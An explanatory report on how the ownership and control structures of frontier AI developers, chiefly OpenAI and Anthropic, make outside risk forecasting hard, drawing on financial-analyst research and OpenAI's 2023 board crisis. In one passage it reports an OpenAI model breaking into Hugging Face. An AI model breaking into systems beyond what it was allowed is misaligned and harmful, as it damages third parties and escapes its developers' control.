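# How opaque ownership and control of AI developers hinders outside risk assessment

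## What must an outsider know to predict a developer's safety decisions?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Before such a company releases a new model, somebody has to decide whether it is safe enough. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes this decision as whether, how and under what conditions a system becomes available. Outsiders trying to predict the decision can start from the model's test results, but they also need some idea of who will decide and what that person or body wants. Ownership is relevant to both, and frontier developers have unusual ownership. A nonprofit appoints the directors of OpenAI's operating company, a trust elects most of Anthropic's board, and Google DeepMind is one unit of a much larger listed company.

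*Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) describes a typical release decision. The company has promised delivery to customers and reserved computing capacity. The safety team wants more testing, the sales team wants to ship, and the finance chief foresees a shortfall for the quarter. The final decision might rest with the safety team, the chief executive, a committee of the board, the full board, a trust or nonprofit that controls the board, an investor with a veto, or a government.

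Many developers publish policies on who makes safety decisions, and the policies differ. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covers twelve of them. At Cohere, a Canadian developer, the chief executive delegates the final decision to the chief scientist. At Microsoft, the executive officers in charge of AI governance or their delegates decide. At Naver, a South Korean internet company, the decision goes up to the board or its risk management committee. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, and the board may reverse it. At Anthropic, Sharma reports, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide. The board and the trust must also approve the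 risk report when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds relatively little to risks other developers already create.

Under most of these policies, executives make the final decision. An outsider with no other information should therefore expect management to decide, and expect intervention by a board, a trust or an investor to be less common.

### The decisions and the people who try to predict them

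A developer's safety decisions include whether to release, delay, restrict or withdraw a model, whether to declare that a model has crossed a danger threshold, and whether to change the safety policy itself. OpenAI made several of these decisions within a month in 2026. In early August it paused some internal work on Astra, an upcoming model, and delayed the wider release because of the model's skill at cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026). On 18 August it announced a rewrite of its Preparedness Framework, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, cited the evidence about Astra and a separate incident in which an OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a company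 that hosts AI models. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* declared that Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to do so.

Different people or bodies may make these decisions. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has crossed a threshold, while the chief executive makes the final decision on release. A forecaster who knows who controls releases may still not know who controls the earlier finding about the threshold.

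An outside assessor is anyone who judges a developer's risks without having authority inside the company. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) observes that independent evaluators can look and warn but cannot stop a release. How much a warning achieves therefore depends on how others respond to it, which the evaluator has to predict. Assessors with closer access still face this problem. In November 2026, OpenAI began a pilot that places assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce inside the company (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). They may learn far more about the models and how staff work, but OpenAI still makes the release decision.

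Other assessors need the prediction for other reasons. Rating projects compare developers and need to judge whether a written commitment will hold under pressure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), for example, gives the Emirati developer G42 54% for its decision-making rules, with a zero on the item on naming an owner for each risk. Regulators have to choose where to look and whether to act before or after a release. California's Senate Bill 53 gives them some information by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. An insurer needs the probability of a dangerous release to price a policy. Investors mostly worry about the opposite event, a costly delay, and Sharma suggests that boards ask the finance chief to model a 90-day delay before approving a launch. Forecasters have to attach a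 number to the decision, and often a date.

### Ownership, votes and vetoes

A shareholder normally has both cash-flow rights, which are a claim on the company's profits and value, and control rights, which are the power to elect directors, block actions or decide directly. In a company with one kind of share, the two rise together, so a holder of 30% of the shares has 30% of the value and 30% of the votes. Frontier developers often separate them. For example, Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the general shareholder vote through a single share with no economic rights, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing. An outsider who knows only what percentage of such a company each shareholder owns can tell who gains from a release, but knows much less about who can prevent one.

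Companies separate voting rights from economic rights mainly by issuing different classes of shares. Anthropic's Class A and Class N shares have the same claim on profits, but Class A shares carry one vote each and Class N shares normally carry none. Strategic business partners hold most of the Class N shares.

A body with no ordinary owners may also control a developer. One example is a nonprofit parent, an organisation without shareholders that controls a business. The OpenAI Foundation holds about 26% of OpenAI's operating company yet can appoint and remove all of the company's directors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Another example is a purpose trust, whose trustees must serve a stated aim rather than named beneficiaries. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust exists to keep the company's pursuit of profit tied to its mission, and it elects a majority of the board through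 a special share class. Even such a body may ultimately answer to shareholders. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped to design the trust as outside lawyers, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that their original version let a large enough majority of stockholders amend it without the trustees' consent.

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Interviewed in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates the difference with Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter. Musk offered far more than the directors' advisers thought the company was worth. In Gadinis's account, the directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought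 Musk the wrong person to run a public forum. PBC status is meant to let directors refuse in such a case, but it does not oblige them to, and the experts Ortutay consulted think Anthropic keeps wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Knowing that a developer is a PBC therefore helps an outsider only a little in predicting its safety decisions, since its directors can lawfully either delay a profitable release or approve it.

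Investors may also have protective provisions, which are contract or charter terms that let them block specific actions without holding a majority of votes. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), earlier versions of Anthropic's charter required certain matters to be approved by either 61% of the directors or the one director elected by preferred shareholders. A secret agreement listed those matters, so an outsider could see that the investor-elected director had special powers but not whether they applied to any safety decision.

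### Hidden facts and hard-to-read facts

That secret list is an example of opacity, which means that outsiders cannot see facts about ownership or control. Complexity is a different problem, where the facts are public but hard to turn into a prediction.

Anthropic's trust agreement became public in October 2026, but it is difficult to understand. On 7 October, loops noted that the agreement was not public and could only presume that it let some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. Anthropic filed the agreement with its prospectus on 26 October, so anyone could then look up, for example, who may go to court to enforce it. An outside shareholder or group may do so only with at least 10% of a specially defined pool of votes, held for a year and throughout the lawsuit.

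Anthropic's prospectus settled some questions about who controls the company but left others open. Before the filing, the financial data company PitchBook (2026) scored Anthropic's governance at 8.0, with a possible range of 5.5 to 8.5, the widest on its scorecard. It did not yet know whether the founders would have control or whether the trust would keep its status, both of which the prospectus made clear. But Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate for management to defer to the board on a dangerous release. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading by a writer on AI, concludes that the founders will largely run the company and can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. An outsider who knew only that the trust can elect most directors would reach a different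 conclusion.

OpenAI, for example, hides little about who is responsible for its safety decisions, but the information is spread across several documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* makes one subsidiary, OpenAI OpCo LLC, responsible for complying with California's law, and another, OpenAI Ireland Limited, responsible for complying with the European Union's code of practice, overseen by the Irish subsidiary's own board. Important changes to the framework go to that board and to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation. An appendix of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI is now rewriting, covers who approves a deployment. The safety committee's power to halt a release is in a memorandum with California's attorney general. An outsider can read all of these documents and still be unsure which body would act first.

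Opacity and complexity call for different remedies. More disclosure reduces opacity, but the extra documents could make complexity worse. Complexity calls for explanation, expertise or a simpler structure. Researchers have looked for the same problem among financial analysts who forecast the earnings of companies with complicated ownership.

Neither remedy fully covers the gap between formal power and the power people use in practice. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its legal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, he returned, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, so the episode is weak evidence about how a board would handle a dangerous model, but much better evidence that employees and investors can undo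 a formal decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as being able, in practice, to detect a problem, challenge a decision and intervene in time to change the outcome. They call a stop authority that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". By that standard, an outsider should discount several of the powers described above until somebody exercises them.

### A simple model of the forecast

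A short formula shows how much it is worth to know who decides. The probability that a developer halts a release is a weighted average over everyone who might make the decision:

P(halt) = sum over possible deciders of P(that decider rules) × P(halt given that decider)

Suppose a developer's board would halt a release with probability 0.8 and its management with probability 0.1, and each is equally likely to have the final say. An outsider who does not know which one decides should put the probability of a halt at 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45.

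The Brier score measures the accuracy of such forecasts as the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the company halts and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, and a person who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. When a forecast equals the true probability p, its expected score is p × (1 − p). The outsider who forecasts 0.45 can therefore expect 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475, hardly better than the score for always answering 0.5. An outsider who knows who makes the decision can forecast 0.8 when the board does, for an expected score of 0.16, and 0.1 when management does, for an expected score of 0.09. The average of these two expected scores is 0.125.

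The gap between the two outsiders is 0.1225, the variance of the two probabilities. Both 0.8 and 0.1 lie 0.35 from their mean, and 0.35 squared is 0.1225. With two possible deciders, the gap equals w × (1 − w) × (a − b)², where w is the chance that the board decides, and a and b are the probabilities that the board and management, respectively, would halt. The table shows the gap for different values of w, a and b.

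| Chance that the board rules | Board halts | Management halts | Forecast without knowing who rules | Expected score without knowing | Expected score with knowing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.2475 | 0.125 | 0.1225 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.1411 | 0.097 | 0.0441 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.2475 | 0.245 | 0.0025 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |

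The gap disappears when both possible deciders would choose the same way, so not knowing who decides harms a forecast only when they would choose differently. The gap also shrinks when one decider is very likely to be in charge, which is roughly what the published policies suggest about management. The forecast is 0.45 in both the first and third cases, but learning who decides improves the forecast a great deal in the first case and almost not at all in the third. Even in the first case, about half of the expected error remains, because a known decider could still choose either option.

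Being wrong about who decides can produce a worse forecast than not knowing. Suppose an outsider studies the published structure, concludes that the board decides, and forecasts 0.8, when in practice management decides. The expected score is then 0.58, which is worse than the 0.2125 expected for an outsider who admitted to not knowing and forecast 0.45. Complexity is dangerous in this way because outsiders can confidently misread a complex structure, whereas a reader who knows that a document is missing has some reason to hedge.

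The model assumes that exactly one party decides, but some structures let any of several parties stop a release. If the board and management could each halt a release alone, and judged independently, the probability of a halt would be 1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.82, nearly double the earlier forecast from the same two inclinations. The model also leaves out how deciders anticipate each other. A chief executive who expects the board to reverse a release may withhold the AI system first, and outsiders would then see a management decision that the board had strongly influenced.

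A board, a chief executive and most investors would probably all agree to hold back a model with obvious and severe dangers, and to release one with trivial risks. They are more likely to disagree when the evidence is ambiguous and delay is expensive, because those with large cash-flow rights then lose most by waiting, while trustees without a financial stake lose nothing. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, made much the same point to Ortutay about Anthropic's commitments, saying that the real test comes when the public benefit is costly.

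## Does complicated ownership make analysts' forecasts worse?

Financial analysts forecast how much listed companies will earn, and the companies later publish the actual figures, so researchers can test whether analysts make larger mistakes about companies with complicated ownership. The results are mixed. Forecasts are less accurate for American companies whose insiders hold many more votes than their economic stake would normally give them, and probably a little less accurate for companies in long chains of ownership. But a comparison across 22 economies found no average effect of separating control from economic stake, and some ownership links improve forecasts.

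### Measuring a bad forecast

The usual measure of error is the gap between forecast and actual earnings per share, ignoring its sign, as a percentage of the share price:

Forecast error = |forecast earnings per share − actual earnings per share| ÷ share price × 100

If analysts expect a company to earn 1.00 yuan a share, but it earns 0.87 yuan and its share price is 20 yuan, the forecast error is 0.13 ÷ 20, or 0.65% of the share price. Dividing by the share price makes errors comparable between companies with cheap and expensive shares. Dividing by earnings would do this too, but Taylor explains in *Ownership Structure and Analysts’ Earnings Forecasts* (2007) that it produces extreme values when earnings are close to zero.

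Dispersion measures how much analysts disagree. Researchers calculate it by dividing the standard deviation of the forecasts for a company by the typical forecast or by the share price. If three analysts forecast 0.90, 1.00 and 1.10 yuan, the standard deviation is 0.10 yuan and the dispersion is 10% of the median forecast. Low dispersion does not guarantee accuracy, because analysts can all be wrong in the same way. In *The Information Environment in China*, Chen, Dedman and colleagues found that analysts agreed more closely about more profitable companies but made larger errors in forecasting them.

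The studies estimate how error or dispersion changes with ownership while holding other features of the company constant. They usually report a t-statistic, which is the estimate divided by its standard error. Researchers conventionally treat a value above about 2 or below about -2 as unlikely to come from chance alone. Even a small effect can have a large t-statistic if the sample is big enough.

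### Chains of companies

In a pyramid, an owner controls one company, which controls another, and so on down to the company whose shares trade on a stock exchange. If the owner holds 51% of the first of three companies, and each company holds 51% of the next, the owner has majority control of the last company but a claim on only about 13% of its profits (0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51).

Liu (2016), in *Ownership structure and analysts' forecast properties*, studied 553 non-financial Chinese companies between 2008 and 2012, covering 1,384 company-years (one company in one year). The median pyramid had three layers and the longest had seven. Forecasts missed by 0.65% of the share price on average, and each extra layer was associated with another 0.145 percentage points of error, about a fifth of the average. For the company in the example above, one more layer would raise the expected miss from 0.13 yuan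 a share to about 0.16. Liu's controls included company size, debt, losses, earnings volatility, the number of analysts and several features of the board.

The estimate is uncertain. Its t-statistic is 1.80, and the 95% range runs from a tiny decrease in error to an increase of about 0.30 points per layer. Liu repeated the analysis in several ways and found an effect in the same direction each time, but its size varied a great deal.

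| Version of the analysis | Extra error per layer, in percentage points | t-statistic (absolute value) |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 0.145 | 1.80 |
| Previous year's ownership as the starting point, to guard against reverse causation | 0.112 | 2.09 |
| Chief executive's shareholding in place of all managers' | 0.069 | 1.93 |
| Different forecast database, 3,796 company-years | 0.021 | 1.85 |

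On the largest sample, the effect is only a seventh of the main estimate. Even the main estimate is small. Companies that made a loss had forecast errors about 3 percentage points larger, roughly twenty times the main estimate for an extra layer of ownership.

Liu found no significant relation between the number of layers and the dispersion among analysts' forecasts, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule one out. The 95% range runs from about 11 points less dispersion per layer to 16 points more, against an average of 38%. If layers increase error without increasing dispersion, analysts are being misled in the same direction, and checking whether they agree would not reveal the problem.

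Hsu, Liu and Nathan (2020), in *Corporate organizational structure, tax havens and analyst forecast properties*, counted the layers of subsidiaries below the listed company. They used Taiwanese companies, which must disclose all their affiliates, while American companies must disclose only significant ones. Since the chains were public, this is closer to a test of complexity than of opacity. Analysts still had more difficulty forecasting the earnings of companies with more layers. This effect was stronger in companies that had more holdings in tax havens or a wider gap between control rights and cash-flow rights. The number of subsidiaries in the widest layer made no significant difference, so depth seems to matter more than the number of companies. The result for tax havens suggests that secrecy also contributes, because a published list of affiliates may reveal little about what happens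 inside them.

### Votes without a matching economic stake

Companies with several share classes allow a more precise test of how insider ownership affects forecast accuracy. When a company has only one class, an insider who buys more shares gains both a larger interest in the company's success and more protection from dismissal. The larger interest could encourage honest reporting while the protection discourages it, so the effects may cancel out. According to *Insider ownership and financial analysts' information environment* (2019), a study of American companies with more than one share class, this may be why earlier research in the United States and Spain found no clear link between insider ownership and forecast accuracy.

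The study covers 356 companies and 2,050 company-years from 2000 to 2012, nearly all such companies outside finance. At the median company, insiders controlled 59.5% of the votes in board elections but held 20.8% of the cash-flow rights. The study's main measure of excess control is the insiders' share of votes divided by their share of cash-flow rights. The median ratio was 2.35.

Where this ratio was higher, forecasts were less accurate (t = −3.39) and analysts disagreed more (t = 3.54). When the study examined the two parts of the ratio separately, more votes for insiders went with worse forecasts, while larger cash-flow rights went with better ones. The controls included size, losses, volatile earnings, the time left in the financial year and the make-up of the board. The pattern also held when comparing each company with itself over time. A change in the ratio predicted forecast quality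 more strongly a year later than in the same year, as one would expect if companies gradually told analysts less.

This is the best evidence that a particular kind of complicated ownership harms forecasts, but it does not prove causation. Founders may choose several share classes because their business is already hard to explain to investors. The study tries to correct for this by predicting each company's ownership from traits such as its age, assets and sales growth. Those traits could also affect how hard its earnings are to forecast, which would weaken the correction.

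Haw, Ho and colleagues (2010), in *Analysts' Forecast Properties, Concentrated Ownership and Legal Institutions*, studied the gap between control and cash-flow rights in 22 economies. They found that the gap had no measurable effect on analysts' forecasts on average, but a rather weak harmful effect in a small group of countries with weak legal institutions. In their view, concentrated ownership does not always stop analysts from gathering their own information, even though other research links it to poor financial reporting.

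The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Haw and colleagues counted any controlling owner, whether a family, a state, a bank or another company. The American study counted only insiders, who also decide what analysts hear. Excess votes may harm forecasts most when their holder also controls what analysts hear. Legal institutions cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the effect appeared in the United States, where those institutions are strong.

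### State shareholders

Three studies of Chinese companies reached different conclusions about how state ownership relates to the accuracy of analysts' forecasts. In *Analyst earnings forecast under complex corporate ownership in China*, Huang and Wright (2015) examined 1,298 companies from 2004 to 2011 and found that larger state holdings were associated with less accurate and more optimistic forecasts. Chen and colleagues examined 1,592 companies from 2003 to 2014 but found that errors were smaller and analysts disagreed less where the state held more. Liu found that accuracy improves with state ownership up to about 45% and then worsens.

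Liu estimates that a state holding of S percent contributes 0.054 × S − 0.0006 × S² to forecast accuracy. This contribution peaks at a holding of 45% and returns to zero only at 90%, while the highest holding in the sample was 78%. The curve therefore implies that even companies with very large state holdings are easier to forecast than companies with none, although increases above 45% reduce the benefit.

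Some of the disagreement probably comes from measurement. The state held 32% of the average company in Liu's sample but only 11% in Chen and colleagues' sample, although the years overlap, so the studies must count different types of shares or cover different companies. Chinese policy also changed during the period. Chen and colleagues report that the state's average holding fell from 44% in 2003 to 3.3% in 2014. A 2006 law let the national audit office inspect companies with a history of state ownership and publish the results, and Chen and colleagues credit this monitoring with making those companies' earnings easier to predict. A state shareholder can evidently suppress information or force its disclosure, depending on what the government wants at the time.

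Results for institutional investors, such as pension funds and insurers, are just as inconsistent. Huang and Wright found better forecasts where these investors owned more of a company, Liu found no effect, and Taylor, using 11,659 British forecasts from 1996 to 2001, found worse ones. The type of shareholder a company has is therefore a poor guide to how predictable the company is.

### Analysts who share an owner with the company

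An investment fund may own part of a stockbroker and part of a company that the broker's analysts cover. This could give the analysts better access to the company's managers, or put them under pressure to flatter the company. *Common Ownership and Analyst Forecasts* (Cheng, Luo and Zhang, 2021) examines 321,905 forecasts of American companies from 1990 to 2019. Where one shareholder owned at least 5% of both the broker and the company, the paper compares the broker's analysts with other analysts following the same company in the same year.

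The connected analysts were more accurate (t = 2.87) and no more optimistic. Cheng and colleagues also studied mergers between financial institutions, to check that brokers weren't just assigning better analysts to these companies. The mergers created shared owners for reasons mostly unrelated to the companies, and accuracy improved after them too. Connected analysts were also more likely to get to ask a question on the company's earnings calls, which supports the idea that they have better access. Their advantage was greatest at companies with complex operations, poor-quality earnings or no forecasts from their own managers.

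The evidence on credit ratings is less reassuring. Cheng and colleagues cite Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, who found that common ownership harmed the ratings Moody's gave to companies that shared an owner with it. Cheng and colleagues think regulation may explain the difference. A 2003 settlement with American regulators required ten large investment banks to separate their stock analysts from their investment banking business, and stock analysts must also disclose conflicts of interest.

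### Mechanisms and confounders

Complicated ownership could harm forecasts by making the published accounts worse. Hsu and Liu (2016), in *Organizational structure, agency costs, and accrual quality*, found that in companies where voting and cash-flow rights diverge widely, the quality of reported earnings falls as layers increase. Insiders with secure control may also see little reason to tell outside shareholders much. But complicated ownership could also improve the accounts, because a manager who cannot be dismissed has less need to make the figures look better than they are. Some earlier research found less manipulation of earnings in American companies with several share classes.

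Controlling owners can also divert value. Liu describes how many Chinese groups listed part of a state enterprise and left the rest in an unlisted parent, which kept trading with the listed company. By setting the prices of those trades, the parent could move profit into or out of the listed company. An analyst would then have to predict how the parent would set prices as well as the company's sales.

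A complicated corporate group takes longer to understand, even when its accounts and owners are honest. Gul, Hsu and Liu (2017) found in *Parent-Subsidiary Investment Layers and Audit Fees* that Taiwanese companies with more layers of subsidiaries pay higher audit fees. Auditors can see a company's books, so access alone does not remove the extra work, although part of the higher fee may compensate them for risk. Extra work best explains how complexity could make forecasts worse, while worse reporting better explains how opacity could.

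The effects of these mechanisms are hard to separate from those of other differences between companies. Companies with complicated ownership may also be larger, more indebted or in more volatile businesses, and researchers can control only for the differences they measure. Analysts also choose which companies to follow. *Concentrated Control, Analyst Following and Valuation* (Lang, Lins and Miller, 2002) studied more than 2,500 companies in 27 countries and found that analysts tend to avoid those with reasons to withhold or manipulate information, such as companies where a family or the management is the largest holder of control rights. Studies of forecasts leave out companies that have none. Liu required at least three analysts per company, and the main sample covered only about a quarter of China's listed companies. If the most confusing companies attract no analysts, the studies will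 tend to understate the harm.

### Do the results carry over to safety decisions?

An owner has a much more direct influence on a safety decision than on a company's earnings. Earnings are the sum of thousands of sales and costs, and ownership affects them slightly or through how they are reported. A decision to withhold a model is a single choice by a person or body whose power often comes from the ownership structure. Confusion about ownership should therefore worsen predictions of safety decisions more than earnings forecasts. But management usually has the final say, so the confusion is likely to affect forecasts of a few contested decisions and make little difference to forecasts of routine releases.

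Analysts also get much more practice than people who predict developers' safety decisions. Those in Cheng and colleagues' sample issued nearly four forecasts a year for each company and had followed it for almost four years on average. They can check their forecasts against every annual result. An analyst who misunderstands an ownership pyramid can notice that the forecasts are consistently too high or too low and correct for it without working out why. Somebody predicting safety decisions has few comparable cases to learn from, and some decisions leave no public trace. If a developer postpones a model it never announced, no outsider can score a forecast about it. Mistakes about who holds power can therefore last longer.

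For the same reason, a study like Liu's is unlikely for AI developers soon. Liu needed 1,384 company-years to reach a t-statistic of 1.80. T-statistics grow roughly with the square root of the number of observations, so an effect of the same relative size in a sample of 50 safety decisions would give a t-statistic of about 0.34 (1.80 × √(50 ÷ 1,384)), which would be indistinguishable from chance. Even a real and fairly important effect of ownership could go undetected for years.

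Ownership that weakens honest reporting should do more damage to predictions about whether a model will cross a danger threshold than to predictions about its release date. A company's managers have some freedom in calculating its earnings, within accounting rules and subject to an audit. A developer has similar freedom in declaring whether its model has crossed a threshold, since it applies its own policy, often relies on its own tests, and has no standards as settled as those in accounting. A public release is harder to misreport because customers can see whether they have access, although a developer can still blur the matter with a limited preview. The legal result from Haw and colleagues also suggests that predictions about thresholds would suffer more. American law on financial reporting is strong, but rules on safety reporting are recent and much narrower, so in this respect even American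 developers may resemble companies in countries with weak institutions.

The motives of those in control differ as well. The OpenAI Foundation controls every board seat and owns about 26% of the operating company. That gives it a ratio of about 3.8 by the measure used in the study of American share classes, well above the median of 2.35. But the excess votes in that study belonged to insiders, who could use them to protect their jobs or to benefit at other shareholders' expense. A nonprofit has no obvious reason to do either, and neither do Anthropic's trustees. Anthropic's founders are more like those insiders, because they manage the company and their voting majority carries no economic rights.

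Analysts can usually assume that owners want higher profits, which helps them predict how a company will behave even when its structure is obscure. When the controller instead has a stated mission, such as benefiting humanity, analysts have much less basis for predicting whether trustees would accept a three-month delay.

It is harder to judge whether outsiders face more or less work than analysts. An analyst can avoid a confusing company and follow a simpler one, but someone assessing the risks of frontier AI can't reasonably leave out OpenAI because its structure is complicated. Assessors therefore have to study the kind of company that tends to be missing from the financial studies. On the other hand, there are only a few frontier developers, and many people study them. One careful, published reading of a charter can save everyone else the effort, which should make complexity less of a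 burden, but it doesn't help with documents that remain secret.

Research on shared owners suggests that an assessor's ties to a developer can bring useful access. But predicting a safety decision is in some ways more like rating a bond than forecasting earnings, because defaults are rare and a rating can be wrong for years before anyone finds out. The harm to Moody's ratings may therefore be a better guide than the improvement in stock analysts' forecasts, especially since AI evaluators are not covered by the rules that protect analysts' independence.

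The financial evidence somewhat supports the view that complicated ownership is a minor obstacle. Liu's largest estimate of the effect of an extra ownership layer on forecasts was about a twentieth of the effect of a loss. In AI, the closest counterparts to a loss are a model's test results and the commercial pressure to release it, so an outsider with limited time should probably study those first. But the earnings studies average over thousands of ordinary company-years, so they are weak evidence about the contested decisions in which ownership matters most.

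## Who controls OpenAI?

Legally, the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI through its power over the board of the operating company, OpenAI Group PBC. But management makes the first decision on each release, and most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Public documents set out most of the legal rights, but outsiders can see much less of how people use them.

### Capped profits and a nonprofit board

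OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money for its models. The nonprofit controlled the subsidiary, which capped investors' returns. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains that any profit above 100 times the value of investors' original holdings would have gone to the nonprofit. The cap would have made a difference only if OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable.

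Investors had no say in choosing the nonprofit's directors either. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion by 2024 and, according to The Decoder, reportedly claimed about 49% of the profits. Yet it had no seat on the nonprofit's board, according to the management professor Alnoor Ebrahim (*In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*). An outsider who read the documents in 2023 would have concluded that the nonprofit's directors could overrule any investor, which was legally true.

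### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. It appointed Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, lost his position as chair of the board and resigned the same day.

Over the weekend, investors pressed the board to take Altman back, and he returned to the offices for talks. Late on Sunday, the board instead chose a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch. By the end of Monday, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and Brockman, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board.

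No employee or investor had a vote that could reverse the dismissal, and the directors could lawfully have refused to back down. But then they would have controlled a company with almost no staff and little prospect of raising money. The staff had leverage because they could threaten to leave together, and Microsoft's job offer made that threat much more credible.

A forecast based on formal power would have been wrong throughout. On Friday, Altman's dismissal seemed likely to last because nobody outside the board could legally overturn it. It still seemed likely to last on Monday morning, when a new chief executive was in place and Altman appeared to be on his way to Microsoft, but he was back the next day.

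The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the episode for the new board and reported in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It also found that concern about AI safety had not prompted the decision, although Stokel-Walker notes that people still dispute exactly what happened. Staff would probably have less reason to revolt over a delayed model, since a delay is a much smaller step than dismissing a popular chief executive.

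### How the nonprofit kept control

In September 2024, news broke that Altman planned to remove the nonprofit board's control of the business. Late that year, investors provided $6.6 billion, which Ebrahim reports would become debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company without profit caps. These investors could not vote for a restructuring, but the condition let them make it expensive for OpenAI to avoid one.

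State officials pushed OpenAI to keep its nonprofit in control. The nonprofit is a Delaware corporation based in California, and the attorneys general of both states supervise charities. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI are all of humanity. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review on 9 October 2024, and OpenAI abandoned its plan to end nonprofit control in May 2025. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes that decision to prompting by Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta.

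OpenAI completed a different restructuring on 28 October 2025. This recapitalisation turned the for-profit business into a public benefit corporation, removed the profit caps, and replaced the old claims on the company with ordinary stock that rises in value with the company. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake. In return for not objecting, the attorneys general secured commitments, most of which appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

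| Right | Who holds it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint OpenAI Group's directors | The Foundation alone | Lasts only while the Foundation holds its special Class N stock |
| Remove those directors | The Foundation, but not exclusively | The agreement does not identify who else can do so |
| Approve a change of mission, a sale of the company or new shares that vote on directors | The Foundation | Does not cover model releases |
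| Require safety measures or halt a release | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee | The contract that gives the company's side of this arrangement is not public |
| Receive 21 days' notice of a change of control or a cut in the Foundation's rights | California's attorney general | A right to notice, not a veto |

In its November 2025 update, Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the restructuring, describes the Foundation's power to appoint directors as exclusive but its power to remove them as shared. Class B stockholders may share that power. A clause in the agreement with California restricts new shares that vote on the election of directors but makes an exception for Class B stock, which suggests that its holders have some voting rights over the board. If other shareholders can remove directors, they could punish them for delaying a release, but the Foundation would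 still choose the replacements.

Another condition requires OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests. This rule is stricter than PBC status alone, but it limits the arguments directors can use more than the decisions they can reach. A director who wants to release a model quickly can argue that the public will benefit from having it, or that a less careful competitor will otherwise get ahead.

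Ebrahim thinks OpenAI's mission has become weaker, because the company's tax filing for 2024 left out the word "safely", which had appeared in earlier filings. The agreement with California ties the mission to the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, not its tax filings, so the omission probably changed no legal duty. But Ebrahim's broader point holds, because a mission that doesn't mention safety gives outsiders little basis for challenging a decision that the directors say serves humanity.

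### Does 26% of the shares mean 26% of the control?

Informed readers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same documents. Ebrahim writes that the nonprofit board, with a 26% stake, has in effect "given up nearly three-quarters of its control over the company". Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, wrote on the day of the recapitalisation that the nonprofit "remains in control of the for-profit" (Taylor 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*).

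Taylor is right about formal control. The 26% stake measures the Foundation's cash-flow rights, while its power to appoint directors comes from the Class N stock. The Foundation could still choose every director if it held only 5% of the ordinary shares and another investor held 60%. When the recapitalisation closed, Microsoft held roughly 27%, slightly more than the Foundation, but gained no power to appoint directors. Ebrahim also writes that the Foundation appoints the whole board, so the disagreement comes from treating a share of the company's value as a share of control over it.

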